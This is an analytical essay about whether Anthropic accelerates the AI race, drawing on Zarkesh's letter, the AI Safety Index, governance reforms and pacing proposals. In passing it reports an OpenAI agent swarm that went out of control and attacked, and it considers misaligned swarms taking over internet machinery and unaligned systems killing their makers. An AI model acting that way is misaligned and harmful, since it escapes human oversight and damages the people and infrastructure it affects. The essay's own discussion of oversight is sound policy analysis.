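Defenders answer that if everyone who fears AI refuses to work on capabilities, the people who remain will care less about the danger. They ask how long a boycott would have to delay AI to be worth that. The question is fair, and critics seldom answer it with a number. But the defenders' argument assumes that careful people change what a company does after they join, and Vendrov's story suggests that the company can also change them. Zarkesh thinks Anthropic has done an enormous amount to make people aware of AI's risks, which suggests that it does more than reassure the public.

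Defenders also say that staff would quit and speak out if Anthropic crossed a line. The employee who disputed the 2025 essay had written down such lines in advance, including a severe or wilful violation of the RSP, misleading the public about it, and abolishing the Long-Term Benefit Trust without a good replacement. The employee had also resolved not to count pay as a reason to stay.

Some staff do speak out. Hubinger did so while still in his job and Jacob Coxon as he left, and Fortune wrote in September 2026 that employees of Anthropic and OpenAI were "breaking ranks". Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher who resigned from Anthropic in February, told colleagues in a letter quoted by American Bazaar that "we constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". So outsiders would probably hear about a flagrant breach. They have less protection against gradual change, because a company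 can weaken a policy without violating anything if it follows its own procedure for revising it.

### Zarkesh's letter

In a letter dated 26 November 2026 and updated on 1 December, Zarkesh says he left partly because he had come to doubt that Anthropic's existence made the world better. He believes that its original premise was sincere, that the company selects altruistic people, and that Amodei cares immensely about the world, but he traces much of the problem to that altruism.

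An employee who believes that Anthropic is more likely than its rivals to do good will see keeping it ahead as a way of doing good, and any decision that might make it lose its lead as irresponsible. This makes it easier to accept a weaker safety rule when the alternative is falling behind. But the reasoning holds only while the rivals are worse. If OpenAI's leaders turn out to be reasonably careful, Anthropic loses its best justification for speeding up, so its staff have a reason to go on thinking badly of OpenAI, whether or not they notice it.

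Zarkesh thinks this affects individuals as well as the institution. People who see themselves as altruists find it very uncomfortable to consider that their work may do harm, and colleagues who share a bias are unlikely to point it out. He says he didn't appreciate how motivated his own reasoning was until he had left. He then had hundreds of conversations with people at other AI companies, in AI safety and in the media.

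As evidence, he describes how Anthropic's strategy changed. At first it was unsure whether to do capabilities research at all. Later it meant to stay near the frontier without accelerating it. Now, he says, it considers progress towards RSI desirable. He also cites two safety measures that Anthropic abandoned under competitive pressure. Version 3 of the RSP removed a commitment to pause in certain conditions even if no other company did. Anthropic also reversed a decision to end zero data retention, an arrangement under which it does not store a business customer's exchanges with Claude. Misuse is harder to investigate without those exchanges.

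These changes fit his explanation, but pressure from investors or an honest change of mind as rivals sped up could also have produced them. The incentive he describes also applies to OpenAI's staff, who have just as much reason to think badly of Anthropic. It applies in reverse to people who resign, who would like to believe they were right to go. He gives a good reason to distrust Anthropic's opinion of its rivals, but he doesn't show that the opinion is wrong.

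He praises the company's alignment research, its work with politicians on regulation, and the precedents it has set for safety and transparency. He also counts three recent sacrifices in its favour: admitting embedded evaluators, moving a substantial number of capabilities researchers to safety work, and delaying the next frontier pretraining run, the first and largest stage of training a model.

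Anthropic's latest delay shows how a real sacrifice can achieve little. The company put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei calls this very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (reproduced in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). But Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that it pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continues. He thinks the model behind that figure slightly underestimates the delay. Even if the true figure were several times larger, Anthropic would have given up much more time than the world gained.

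Zarkesh thinks Anthropic is now in an extraordinary position to influence AI for the better, and he doesn't ask it to close. In his view, it no longer needs to look down on its competitors to justify its existence. Anthropic declined to comment on the letter, according to a Business Insider report cited in *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Says the Lab's 'Only We Can Do AI Safely' Stance* (Faisal, 2026).

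### Distrust of OpenAI and of China

Companies that agree to slow down need some trust in each other. Zarkesh argues that even with outside evaluators, some cases will be ambiguous, and each company will have to believe that the others are keeping to the spirit of the deal.

His main example is OpenAI's publication of its models' perplexity losses on 22 November. These figures measure how well a model predicts text, which gives a rough idea of how fast the underlying models are improving, and companies normally guard them closely. Zarkesh calls the disclosure "a true olive branch", because OpenAI had no assurance that anyone would reciprocate. Amodei's essay eight days later gave the disclosure one sentence, which Zarkesh found dismissive, according to IT Home, a Chinese technology site. Zarkesh wrote that it is difficult to lead by example "when you have alienated the people you are trying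 to influence". EconoTimes' *Former Anthropic Researcher Says AI Safety May Require Trust Among Rival Labs* (2026) reports that Zarkesh now considers his earlier view of Altman "far too cynical".

The hostility is real. When a memo from Amodei to his staff leaked in March 2026, the technology journalist Heath (2026) was struck by its "clear, abject disdain" for Altman. Anthropic has also restricted the use of Claude Fable 5 for frontier AI development, saying it feared helping other developers build powerful systems without comparable safeguards.

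It is harder to show that the hostility has prevented an agreement. Altman accepted Amodei's proposal for embedded evaluators within hours. When OpenAI's swarm of agents went out of control, Amodei did not use the incident to attack the company, though he easily could have. He wrote that it would be a mistake to treat it as one company's failure, and that similar but less severe incidents had happened at Anthropic. He also says that some forms of coordination between competitors are legally difficult without government support, which would be an obstacle even without the hostility.

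Zarkesh concedes that OpenAI may have chosen a measure that suits its own competitive position, and that perplexity is only a very rough guide to how dangerous a model is. Anthropic could therefore have sensible reasons for its lukewarm, one-sentence response. But he worries that even Anthropic may be unable to tell those reasons apart from its commercial interests, and one sentence is not enough evidence to settle whether it can.

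Critics similarly argue that Amodei's descriptions of China make cooperation on AI less likely. Amodei wants democratic governments to seek coordination with authoritarian ones, but he also opposes a pause, partly to keep authoritarian states from building AI first. *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), a freelance policy adviser's letter to The Straits Times, argues that China is unlikely to negotiate after Amodei has called it "authoritarian" and a "grave danger". The letter cites a study in which negative descriptions of an adversary made the public less willing to cooperate against a shared threat, but it acknowledges that the study did not cover the leaders who would make a deal.

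Nobody knows how much one chief executive's language matters in Beijing. Amodei's essay did not stop governments from talking, since the White House took steps in September towards an incident-reporting hotline with China, which he applauded. The tension in Amodei's position matters more if a safe slowdown has to last a long time. Lifland thinks it would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, so an international deal is probably necessary. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious. He doesn't say that Anthropic's existence has made things worse, and he calls Amodei's essay a step in the right direction. But if he is right about how long it would take, a company that cites China as a reason to keep going is making the necessary deal harder to reach.

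### If alignment is very hard

Samin goes much further than Zarkesh. He thinks Anthropic's participation in the race makes everyone more likely to die, and likely to die sooner. His view is close to that of writers around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has worked on alignment for more than twenty years and whose leaders now consider the technical project close to hopeless.

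They believe that aligning a superhuman AI is much harder than building one. If so, the dangerous system will arrive first unless something stops its development. One writer who shares this view notes that machine learning has had a widely recognised breakthrough every few years since 2006, including the 2012 image-recognition network AlexNet and the 2017 design behind today's language models. In the same period, the writer says, alignment has had none that the whole field would call a breakthrough. More money may not help much, since each insight may depend on an earlier one that nobody has had yet.

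AI companies hope to use AI systems to speed up safety research. Samin thinks this can't work, because an unaligned superhuman system would kill its makers before it did their alignment research, and a weaker system couldn't solve alignment.

His argument has an obvious gap. An AI could be good enough to do useful research very quickly and still be too weak to overpower the people running it. That might be enough if researchers can check its work, but the two sides disagree in large part about whether they could. Lifland takes the difficulty seriously without thinking the project is hopeless. He expects alignment to take more than a year or two even with AI's help, and he wants to secure enough time for it.

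Twenty years of slow progress show that alignment isn't easy, but not that it can't be solved. Capabilities research also disappointed people for decades before hardware became powerful enough, and alignment researchers now have far more capable models to study. One defender of Anthropic argues, using rough figures, that if the world spends $200 billion on capabilities and $0.1 billion on alignment, a company that adds similar amounts to both barely speeds up capabilities but multiplies the work on alignment. It would be odd if the small acceleration killed everyone and the large increase in safety work made no difference.

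A pessimist can reply that if people survive mainly because governments halt AI development, extra alignment research adds little, while each lost month leaves less time to bring about a halt. So the two sides disagree about what would save us as well as about how hard alignment is. The arguments about lost time, respectability and distrust don't depend on the pessimist being right about this. They would lose most of their force only if alignment turned out to be easy.

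Even Samin has no strong objection to people doing alignment work at Anthropic, though he tells them not to do capabilities work there. He values the alignment work mostly as a way of showing others how hard the problem is. He thinks the company's main contribution could have been to inform the public and press governments to stop the race, so that nobody builds superintelligence until it is safe. Amodei has moved some way in that direction by asking for laws to slow AI down, but he still rejects a halt.

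## The view that Anthropic is better than its rivals and still not good enough

Some people think Anthropic takes more care than any other frontier developer, but they don't think this settles whether to support it.

Zvi Mowshowitz holds this view. In October 2026 he wrote that a company can "both be the best given the alternatives, and insufficient to meet the moment". He credits Anthropic with bold stands and a relatively strong safety culture, though he considers that culture inadequate. If AI safety mainly needs competent people who care about the outcome, he thinks Anthropic could succeed once it fixes some sloppy operations. If the problem is much harder than that, he thinks the outlook is grim for everyone.

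These two possibilities roughly match the intermediate and pessimistic worlds in *Core views on AI safety*. So Anthropic and one of its regular critics largely agree on what the answer depends on, but they differ on how reassuring it is that Anthropic is the best company in the field.

### Safer than whom, or safe enough?

A company can easily meet a relative standard and fail an absolute one. Anthropic might compare well with OpenAI, Google, xAI or whoever else might lead, yet its work might still not be safe enough to go ahead at all.

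The right standard depends on the decision. An engineer who is certain to work for some frontier developer only needs to know how the developers compare, which is why awestover could recommend Anthropic to such people. A legislator deciding whether any company may train a more powerful system needs the absolute standard. Most decisions about support require both standards, because support can affect both which company leads and whether any company slows down.

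Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20 percent if a rival leads, 10 percent if Anthropic leads, and 4 percent if governments make everyone slow down. Support for Anthropic then halves the danger if it puts the company ahead of a rival, but raises it from 4 percent to 10 if it reassures people so much that governments abandon the slowdown. An endorsement that could have either effect reduces the overall danger only if more than three-eighths of Anthropic's added chance of leading comes from rivals rather than from the slowdown. The numbers are illustrative, but in a case like this someone could be sure that Anthropic is half as dangerous as its rivals and still be right to withhold support.

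People often confuse the two standards. *The MisAnthropic Statement*, a public letter timed for the share sale, says that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". This is an absolute judgement, and the letter doesn't say whether any other company is safer. One signatory, Igor Babuschkin, co-founded xAI, which does much worse than Anthropic in the most detailed published comparison. Someone who read only the letter could easily conclude that Anthropic was the least safe AI company.

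### The AI Safety Index

That comparison is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. For the latest edition, published in July, the institute collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, using 37 indicators in six domains. Most of the evidence came from public documents, and five companies, including Anthropic, also answered a questionnaire.

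Seven outside experts then gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew about. They could weigh the indicators within a domain as they saw fit, but they had to grade against absolute standards, not rank the companies against each other. The institute averaged the experts' grades for each domain, counting an A as 4.0 points, and then averaged the six domain scores.

| Domain | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | xAI |
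|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ | D- |
| Current harms | B- | C | C | F |
| Safety frameworks | B- | C+ | C | D |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D | F |
| Governance and accountability | B | C | C- | F |
| Information sharing | B+ | B- | B- | D |
| **Overall** | **C+ (2.66)** | **C (2.28)** | **C (2.01)** | **F (0.65)** |

Anthropic came first overall and missed a B- by 0.04 points. This is a good result compared with its rivals, especially xAI, but a poor one in absolute terms.

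The grade for existential safety matters most to people who fear a catastrophe. It covers a company's plans and research for controlling systems that match or exceed human abilities. Anthropic and OpenAI both got a D+. The institute says Anthropic led every domain except risk assessment, so its average here must have been a little higher than OpenAI's. Most of Anthropic's overall lead comes from governance, current harms and openness. Existential safety counts for only a sixth of the total, so for anyone who cares mainly about human extinction, the lead is smaller than the overall scores suggest.

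One reviewer called Anthropic's plan for reducing the danger "sensible but entirely inadequate". Another part of the report warns of "safety-washing", in which companies advertise their products as safer than the alternatives even though the products barely differ on the largest risks.

The institute acknowledges that the Index's reviewers relied mainly on what companies chose to disclose, which it could not independently verify, and that its method may undervalue safety culture, which is much of what supporters admire in Anthropic. The institute is also not neutral about whether anyone should build superintelligence. One indicator records whether a company endorsed a call to prohibit it until scientists broadly agree that it is safe, and the institute's chair, Max Tegmark, later signed the letter against Anthropic. Sneha Revanur, one of the seven reviewers, is president of Encode, where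 Nathan Calvin works. These ties are a reason for some caution about the low absolute grades, but they cast less doubt on Anthropic's first place, since people inclined to be hard on the company still put it there.

Anthropic's ranking above its rivals could also change. OpenAI led in risk assessment partly because it used a wider range of outside testers. On 9 September, Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute for testing. Three days later, Amodei proposed embedded evaluators. Evaluators inside a company could learn far more than an institute that tests a finished model, but an outside institute may find it easier to publish bad news.

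### Good intentions under pressure

In 2025 a LessWrong contributor guessed that the site's readers tend to be too pessimistic about the decisions Anthropic's leaders will make, and that Anthropic's employees tend to be too optimistic. The contributor was less sure about the readers, but thought they at least judged the leaders' intentions too harshly. The contributor also considered Anthropic the best-managed company trying to build human-level AI, partly because of private knowledge of its executives, but added that this was not a very high bar.

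Another contributor replied that the leaders' integrity mattered less than the pressures they were under. This person expected them to talk more sensibly about AI risk than most people, but did not think this was enough reason to trust them with training runs that could end in extinction. A trillion-dollar industry gives its staff strong financial reasons to believe that rapid progress is inevitable and alignment is solvable, and employees can't discuss most of their work with outsiders who might disagree.

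Like Zarkesh, such people worry more about ordinary bias than about a conspiracy. They also worry about selective reporting and mistakes that nobody catches.

A third contributor had come to trust Google DeepMind slightly more than Anthropic, because Google already had its own money, chips and talent and so had less reason to take risks to get them. The Index rates Anthropic higher, but not everyone in the AI safety community agrees that Anthropic is better than its rivals.

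### The reforms they want

If pressure is the problem, outside checks might fix it but better intentions won't. The contributor who thought both camps were mistaken listed several changes that would be partly reassuring. Most concerned the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can formally choose most of Anthropic's directors but may have little influence in practice. The Index's reviewers added their own requests in 2026. The table combines the two lists with a related complaint about empty board seats.

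| Request | What was publicly known by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Directors chosen by the trust fill most board seats | Met in April, lost in May; a trust seat was still empty in October |
| The trust has full-time staff independent of Anthropic | No clear sign of it |
| A named alignment researcher reports to the trust, ideally as its employee and without Anthropic shares | No clear sign of it |
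| At least one trustee works full time, ideally with expertise in AI | No alignment specialist among the three trustees in mid-2026 |
| Amodei promises not to manoeuvre against the board or trust if they try to remove him | No clear sign of a public promise |
| The trust picks directors without involving Anthropic's leaders | Unknown |
| Anthropic restores its commitment to pause alone | Not met |
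| Anthropic sets numerical danger thresholds | Not met when the reviewers graded it in June |
| Outsiders independently check its safety evaluations | Partly met, through embedded evaluators |
| Anthropic adopts stronger safeguards on military use | Unclear |

The trust's board majority came closest to being a clear success. Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor, notes that Anthropic announced it in April 2026 but a director stepped down the next month. In October, before the share sale, *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) listed three directors elected by the trust, three elected by shareholders and one vacant trust seat, with the chief executive able to break ties.

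Kingston thought the trustees were better equipped to handle foreign policy and economic disruption than loss of control over AI. Mowshowitz reached a similar conclusion from the S-1, writing that the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

The promise from Amodei would address the fear that employees' loyalty could protect him from removal. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023 and took him back within days, after most of the staff threatened to leave. The contributor wanted Amodei to tell staff that he would not fight his removal and that they should not undermine the board either. Amodei may have done so privately. The request has become more important since then if Mowshowitz is right that the S-1 allows the founders and employees together to overrule the trust.

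Mowshowitz concluded from the same filing that Anthropic would accept embedded evaluators unilaterally but would slow down only as part of an industry-wide effort. A month later, Anthropic did postpone a training run. A single delay is still much weaker than a commitment, because a commitment would bind the company even when waiting would hurt it most.

Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) is the first of a planned annual series in which the company assesses itself against five goals, with a closing commentary from the trust. The first goal is that "the technical problems of AI safety are solved". Critics can therefore judge Anthropic against an absolute standard that it chose, although the company also does most of the assessment.

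A defender of the trust, who had spent about a decade on non-profit boards and related committees, found much of the forum criticism frustrating. This person argued that outsiders don't understand how such bodies normally work, and that taking a few months to find the right director is sensible. The defender was comparing the trust with other boards, but the contributor who wanted reforms judged it by the job it has to do, and answered that a normal board would be nowhere near sufficient to govern AI this powerful.

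### Objections from both sides

Critics of Anthropic can object that people rarely withdraw conditional support. If the condition is that Anthropic stays ahead of its rivals on safety, it can keep lowering its standards as long as they lower theirs too. Something like this has already happened. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally. The institute gave Anthropic an overall grade of C+ in both winter 2025 and summer 2026, although Anthropic had loosened its safety policy in between and one reviewer thought the retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

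Some people withdraw their support, as Zarkesh and Coxon did by resigning. Nobody seems to have counted how many others set conditions, saw Anthropic break them and stayed. Supporters who want their conditions to matter should include an absolute requirement and decide in advance what they will do if Anthropic fails to meet it.

Anthropic's supporters, by contrast, object that a standard no company meets gives no guidance. A best grade of D+ for existential safety does little to help a graduate choose between two job offers. A careful company may also attract more criticism than a careless one. The Index's reviewers explicitly weighed military work only for Anthropic, perhaps because it started such work early, even though OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also reversed earlier bans on military use. Executives who conclude that they cannot satisfy their critics have less reason to try.

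The complaint is fair where the only choice is between companies. It is weaker for governments, which can restrict all of them, and for people who could work on something else. Nate Soares, president of MIRI, suggests another way to judge a company in an unsafe industry in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026). He is not confident whether it is moral to build a technology that threatens everyone because you could do it more safely than your competitors. But he thinks anyone who takes on that responsibility has an even greater responsibility to do everything possible to change the circumstances.

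A company could pass that test without first making superintelligence safe. Soares thinks Anthropic fails it, partly because Amodei changed the subject when the television journalist Anderson Cooper asked him in September whether AI could kill all humans. One evasive answer is weak evidence against Amodei, who published a call to slow the whole industry that same month, but it suggests he is less frank on television than in his essays.

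The requested reforms differ greatly in how much they would affect Anthropic's ability to compete. Anthropic could pay for independent trust staff, or Amodei could promise not to resist the board, without giving up any computing power or falling behind a rival, so competition is a weak reason for leaving those requests unmet. A binding promise to pause even if rivals continue could make Anthropic lose its lead, so its supporters can defend refusing that request much more easily.

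## Whether Anthropic has sped up the race

Several people who dealt with Anthropic in its first two years say they came to believe that it would not push the frontier of AI capabilities. It now routinely releases models that do. Whether it broke a promise matters mostly for how far to trust it. That is a separate question from whether it sped up the race, because a company could keep such a promise and still make its rivals hurry, or break it without speeding them up much.

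### What early supporters heard

Dustin Moskovitz, one of the first investors in Anthropic, said in a public comment that is no longer online that he believed the company had an explicit policy of not advancing the frontier. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer who follows AI closely, says he discussed the company's plans with Dario Amodei at some length in late October 2022. He understood that Anthropic would train models at or beyond the frontier for safety research but release only second-best ones, waiting for another company to release something stronger before catching up. Mikhail Samin reports that Nishad Singh, a former executive at Sam Bankman-Fried's exchange FTX, had the same impression, and that Anthropic's leaders gave similar assurances to job candidates.

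All of this comes from memories of conversations. The closest written statement is *Core views on AI safety*, which explains why Anthropic held back the first Claude but doesn't promise to hold back later models. Samin also quotes an early remark from the company's side that it shouldn't race ahead, build far bigger models than other organisations, or stir up hype about them. But in a pitch to investors that leaked in April 2023, Anthropic planned a model ten times as capable as the strongest AI of the day, and predicted that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch.

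The first two generations of Claude fitted the policy Gwern described. Claude 2 could read longer documents than its rivals, but it was clearly weaker than OpenAI's GPT-4. Then in March 2024 Anthropic launched Claude 3 and advertised its largest version, Opus, as better than GPT-4 on most of the usual tests. Later that month Opus passed GPT-4 on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where people choose the better of two anonymous answers. OpenAI regained first place with an updated model about two weeks later.

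People who remembered the assurance were upset, and some of them asked Anthropic's staff about it. At one social event, employees answered that not pushing the frontier had never been an explicit commitment. They said it might have described the company's priorities a couple of years earlier, but that this was different from a policy. The questioner later regretted letting the conversation move on.

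Whether Anthropic broke a promise by releasing Claude 3 depends on how the promise was worded. A LessWrong poll after the launch had separate questions on whether staff had promised not to advance the frontier "meaningfully" and whether they had promised not to advance it at all. The release plainly broke the stricter promise, if anyone made it. It is arguable whether it broke the looser one, since GPT-4 was already a year old and OpenAI retook the lead two weeks later.

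Forum writers have offered explanations ranging from a misunderstanding to a lie. One argued that even an honest misunderstanding would be serious, because Amodei was raising large sums for a dangerous technology and the people he misled had a lot of influence over whether he got the money. Another thought nobody should have believed the promise, since almost no commercial research company with hundreds of staff would hold itself back for long. A third replied that the promise had seemed more believable before ChatGPT started a commercial boom.

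Most likely, Amodei described a real intention in 2022 and his listeners took it for a policy. Two people who reported separate conversations with him remembered much the same thing, so they are unlikely to have invented it. Their accounts can't show whether he meant the intention to bind the company if circumstances changed. But Anthropic doesn't seem to have announced a change of plan before it launched Claude 3, and it could have guessed that some of its backers would care.

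### How the stated strategy changed

Anthropic had its first Claude months before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so it could have launched a popular chatbot first and chose not to. That choice is the best evidence that its early caution was sincere, and the company probably gave up a great deal by waiting. It is less clear how much extra time the delay gave anyone else, because OpenAI launched within months anyway.

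Zarkesh says Anthropic first had doubts about capabilities research, then tried to stay near the frontier, and eventually came to welcome recursive self-improvement. He wasn't there for the first stage, but the public record supports the second fairly well. Anthropic wrote in 2023 about needing models close to the best available, and by 2024 it was advertising its own as the best.

In his October 2026 reply to Nathan Calvin, which Mowshowitz reproduces in full, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had held its basic theory of change for many years, and that he had learned repeatedly that the race to the top works far better from the frontier. Anthropic's aim of influencing other companies may well have stayed the same. But a company that believes it can do this far better from the frontier has a strong reason to lead, which is hard to reconcile with a policy of releasing second-best models.

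Amodei's public position on RSI is more cautious than the attitude Zarkesh describes inside the company. In a September essay, Amodei wrote that RSI must be pursued "very carefully, if at all". He also wrote that it was already starting to happen across the industry, including at Anthropic, and that it had made AI advance drastically faster since roughly the summer.

He reconciles the two by treating RSI as a matter of degree. For years AI companies have used models for routine jobs such as making chips run calculations more efficiently or writing code to filter data. At the far end, a model would build its successor and that model the next, with no human intervention or understanding. Amodei calls this "full RSI" and thinks any company would be unwise to attempt it. Anthropic can therefore pursue a good deal of RSI while opposing full RSI. But it is hard to decide where to stop, and a company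 that stops early may fall behind one that doesn't.

### What the 2026 figures show

The available figures cover how close the leading companies are to each other, how much computing power Anthropic buys, and how much of its research its own models do. Each is some evidence of how fast the race is moving, but much weaker evidence of whether Anthropic has sped it up.

Amodei says American frontier companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, and the gaps between the American companies are smaller still. Anthropic's lead with Mythos was several months. If the leader had vanished on a given day, the best remaining model would have been only that far behind, so the lead is a rough ceiling on how far Anthropic's own models had moved the frontier at that moment. This ceiling doesn't cover indirect effects. Rivals may have worked faster for years because Anthropic existed,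 or may have learned from its products, in which case the second-placed company would also have been further back without Anthropic.

Spending on computing power shows how hard Anthropic is competing. It has $800 billion of chip contracts. Manufacturers can't make enough chips for everyone, so some of this spending takes chips away from other developers, and that part changes who does AI work more than how much gets done. But orders this large also lead suppliers to build factories and data centres that they would otherwise build later or not at all. The $800 billion total doesn't show how much of the spending has each effect.

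The share of research that AI does is the figure closest to recursive self-improvement (RSI). In June, *Claude writes 80% of its code, calls for AI pause* (Stan, 2026) reported that Claude wrote 80 percent of Anthropic's production code. Code is only part of research, and a program can be long without being useful, so this doesn't mean that Anthropic was moving five times as fast. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* goes beyond code to track how much AI research and development AI performs, how well people oversee its agents, and how the company divides its computing power. According to Calvin's list, Claude "leads" 26 percent of AI development tasks.

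Suppose all tasks used to take equally long, Claude now finishes the ones it leads instantly, and people do the rest at their old speed. The same work would then take 74 percent as long, which makes research about 1.35 times as fast. The true speedup could be higher, because Claude also helps with tasks it doesn't lead, or lower, because someone has to check its work and experiments still have to wait for chips.

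Outsiders have seen better evidence and still can't give a confident answer. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on extensive internal data. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both METR's evaluators and Anthropic's own researchers remained very uncertain about what it showed overall. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could accelerate other developers. That concern is reasonable for a company that wants to slow the race, but the redactions also protect trade secrets. As a result, the public can't check the evidence that bears most directly on whether Anthropic is accelerating.

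On the same day, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. If they had, Anthropic's research was speeding up sooner than the company had recognised. This still wouldn't show that Anthropic was speeding up the whole field, since Amodei describes the same process at other companies.

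### Who followed whom

Release dates are a more direct way to check whether Anthropic puts pressure on its rivals. If Anthropic introduces a new kind of product and the others rush to match it, Anthropic's release should come first. The table gives the month in which each of the three leading American companies first offered four important kinds of system to at least some users.

| Kind of system | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
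|---|---|---|---|
| General chatbot | November 2022 | March 2023 | March 2023 |
| Model that reasons at length before answering | September 2024 | February 2025 | December 2024 |
| Agent that operates a computer or web browser | January 2025 | October 2024 | December 2024 |
| Coding agent for a programmer's command line | April 2025 | February 2025 | June 2025 |

OpenAI and Anthropic each released two of the systems first. Both of Anthropic's let a model act on a computer by itself, and coding agents became Anthropic's main business as well as a tool for its own research. This gives some support to Zarkesh's claim, for which he offers no figures, that Anthropic pressured OpenAI and Google to concentrate on RSI. The order of release also suggests that Anthropic didn't start the chatbot race or the move to reasoning models, both of which sped up the field a great deal.

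The order of the releases doesn't show that one caused the next. Google released its browser agent only two months after Anthropic's, and OpenAI released its own a month after that, so both companies had probably started work before they saw Anthropic's. Anthropic's launch might have led them to release theirs a few weeks earlier or to invest more afterwards, but the dates aren't enough to establish either effect.

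The best-known cases of one AI company's product alarming another are between Google and OpenAI. Google declared a "code red" in December 2022 over ChatGPT, and Sam Altman declared one at OpenAI three years later after Google's Gemini 3 did well. So these two companies would have had plenty of reason to race each other without Anthropic. A third strong competitor can still add to the pressure, particularly in coding, where Anthropic did best. Its success there probably affected its rivals' plans, but nobody has shown by how much.

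### Amodei's proposals for pacing

Amodei calls deliberate slowing "pacing the frontier". He wants companies to have enough time to align and safeguard each model, and he wants outsiders to confirm that they have done it. He doesn't mean halting training or technical progress. He thinks even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time well.

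His September essay gave two reasons for urgency, the faster progress since the summer and the attack by OpenAI's swarm of agents. He feared that within 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet's machinery and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

He proposed three steps. Companies would first accept embedded evaluators, much as some banks have government supervisors working alongside their staff. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone could verify compliance. Anthropic can take only the first step alone.

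In November Amodei turned the plan into five principles for legislation:

- Companies assess the risks each time they begin training a new frontier model or using one internally, and disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders test the models and audit the security around them.
- Every frontier developer admits embedded evaluators.
- A waiting period, at first perhaps 60 to 90 days, keeps a significantly more capable model out of the work of improving future models.
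- The government can block models that reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security.

The waiting period is the most direct attempt to slow RSI. A company could still sell the new model or use it for safety research, but its capabilities researchers would have to use the previous one for two or three months. Eli Lifland's group used its model of AI progress to estimate the effect. Lifland writes that a 60-to-90-day rule from January 2027, applied generously to every small improvement, would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months. It would delay AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. He welcomes the rule but wants a longer period, and he stresses that the estimates are very uncertain.

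He is less keen on the fifth principle, because someone has to judge whether a company's safeguards are good enough for a given model, and the science of risk assessment is too weak to settle disagreements about that. He would cap the computing power that companies may use for AI research and development, which an inspector can measure without deciding how dangerous a model is. Amodei's approach has the advantage of giving companies a reason to make real progress on safety, because those that do can go faster.

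### What Anthropic has slowed so far

Anthropic has taken several steps of its own since September. The table gives their announced size and the main doubt about each.

| Measure | Timing | Size | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Promised 12 September; at work by November | Employee-like access for several organisations | They can report a problem but can't stop a training run |
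| Delay to the next pretraining run | November 2026 to January 2027 | At least six weeks | Other research continues |
| Waiting period before new models help improve future ones | Announced 30 November | 14 days for each model that advances the frontier | Short, and so far an experiment |
| Staff moved to safety work | Announced 30 November | More than 100 additional engineers | About 2 percent of all employees |

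Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, reported the first of these on the day Amodei proposed it. Access matters because rivals are unlikely to trust each other's promises to slow down unless outsiders can check them, though it doesn't slow anything by itself. METR's work shows what such access can achieve and where it can fall short. Anthropic could redact non-public information from METR's published findings, but METR kept the right to say that material had been redacted and whether its conclusions depended on that material.

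News reports described the training delay differently. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, wrote that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models. Deutscher (2026), in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic's internal safety efforts*, wrote that it had paused the development of its next model. The passage that StanislavKrym posted on LessWrong covers only pretraining, which Anthropic delayed mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy the model. Amodei added that no incident had prompted the decision.

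One reader of that post asked whether the delay was "safety-washing", suggesting that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining other models and been about to spend the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that a chief executive who lied about this so publicly would risk an employee exposing him. That risk makes an outright fake unlikely, but it does less to rule out a real delay that was conveniently timed, because an employee would have no lie to expose.

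Lifland's estimate of two or three days suggests that even a sincere delay of this kind slows the field very little. He thinks the 14-day waiting period would matter more if Anthropic kept to it throughout the coming acceleration. In his model, that would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. But both measures are also meant to make models safer, which these estimates don't count. Six weeks of better security could be worthwhile even if it barely slowed the frontier, especially if it stopped someone from stealing the next model and joining the race with it.

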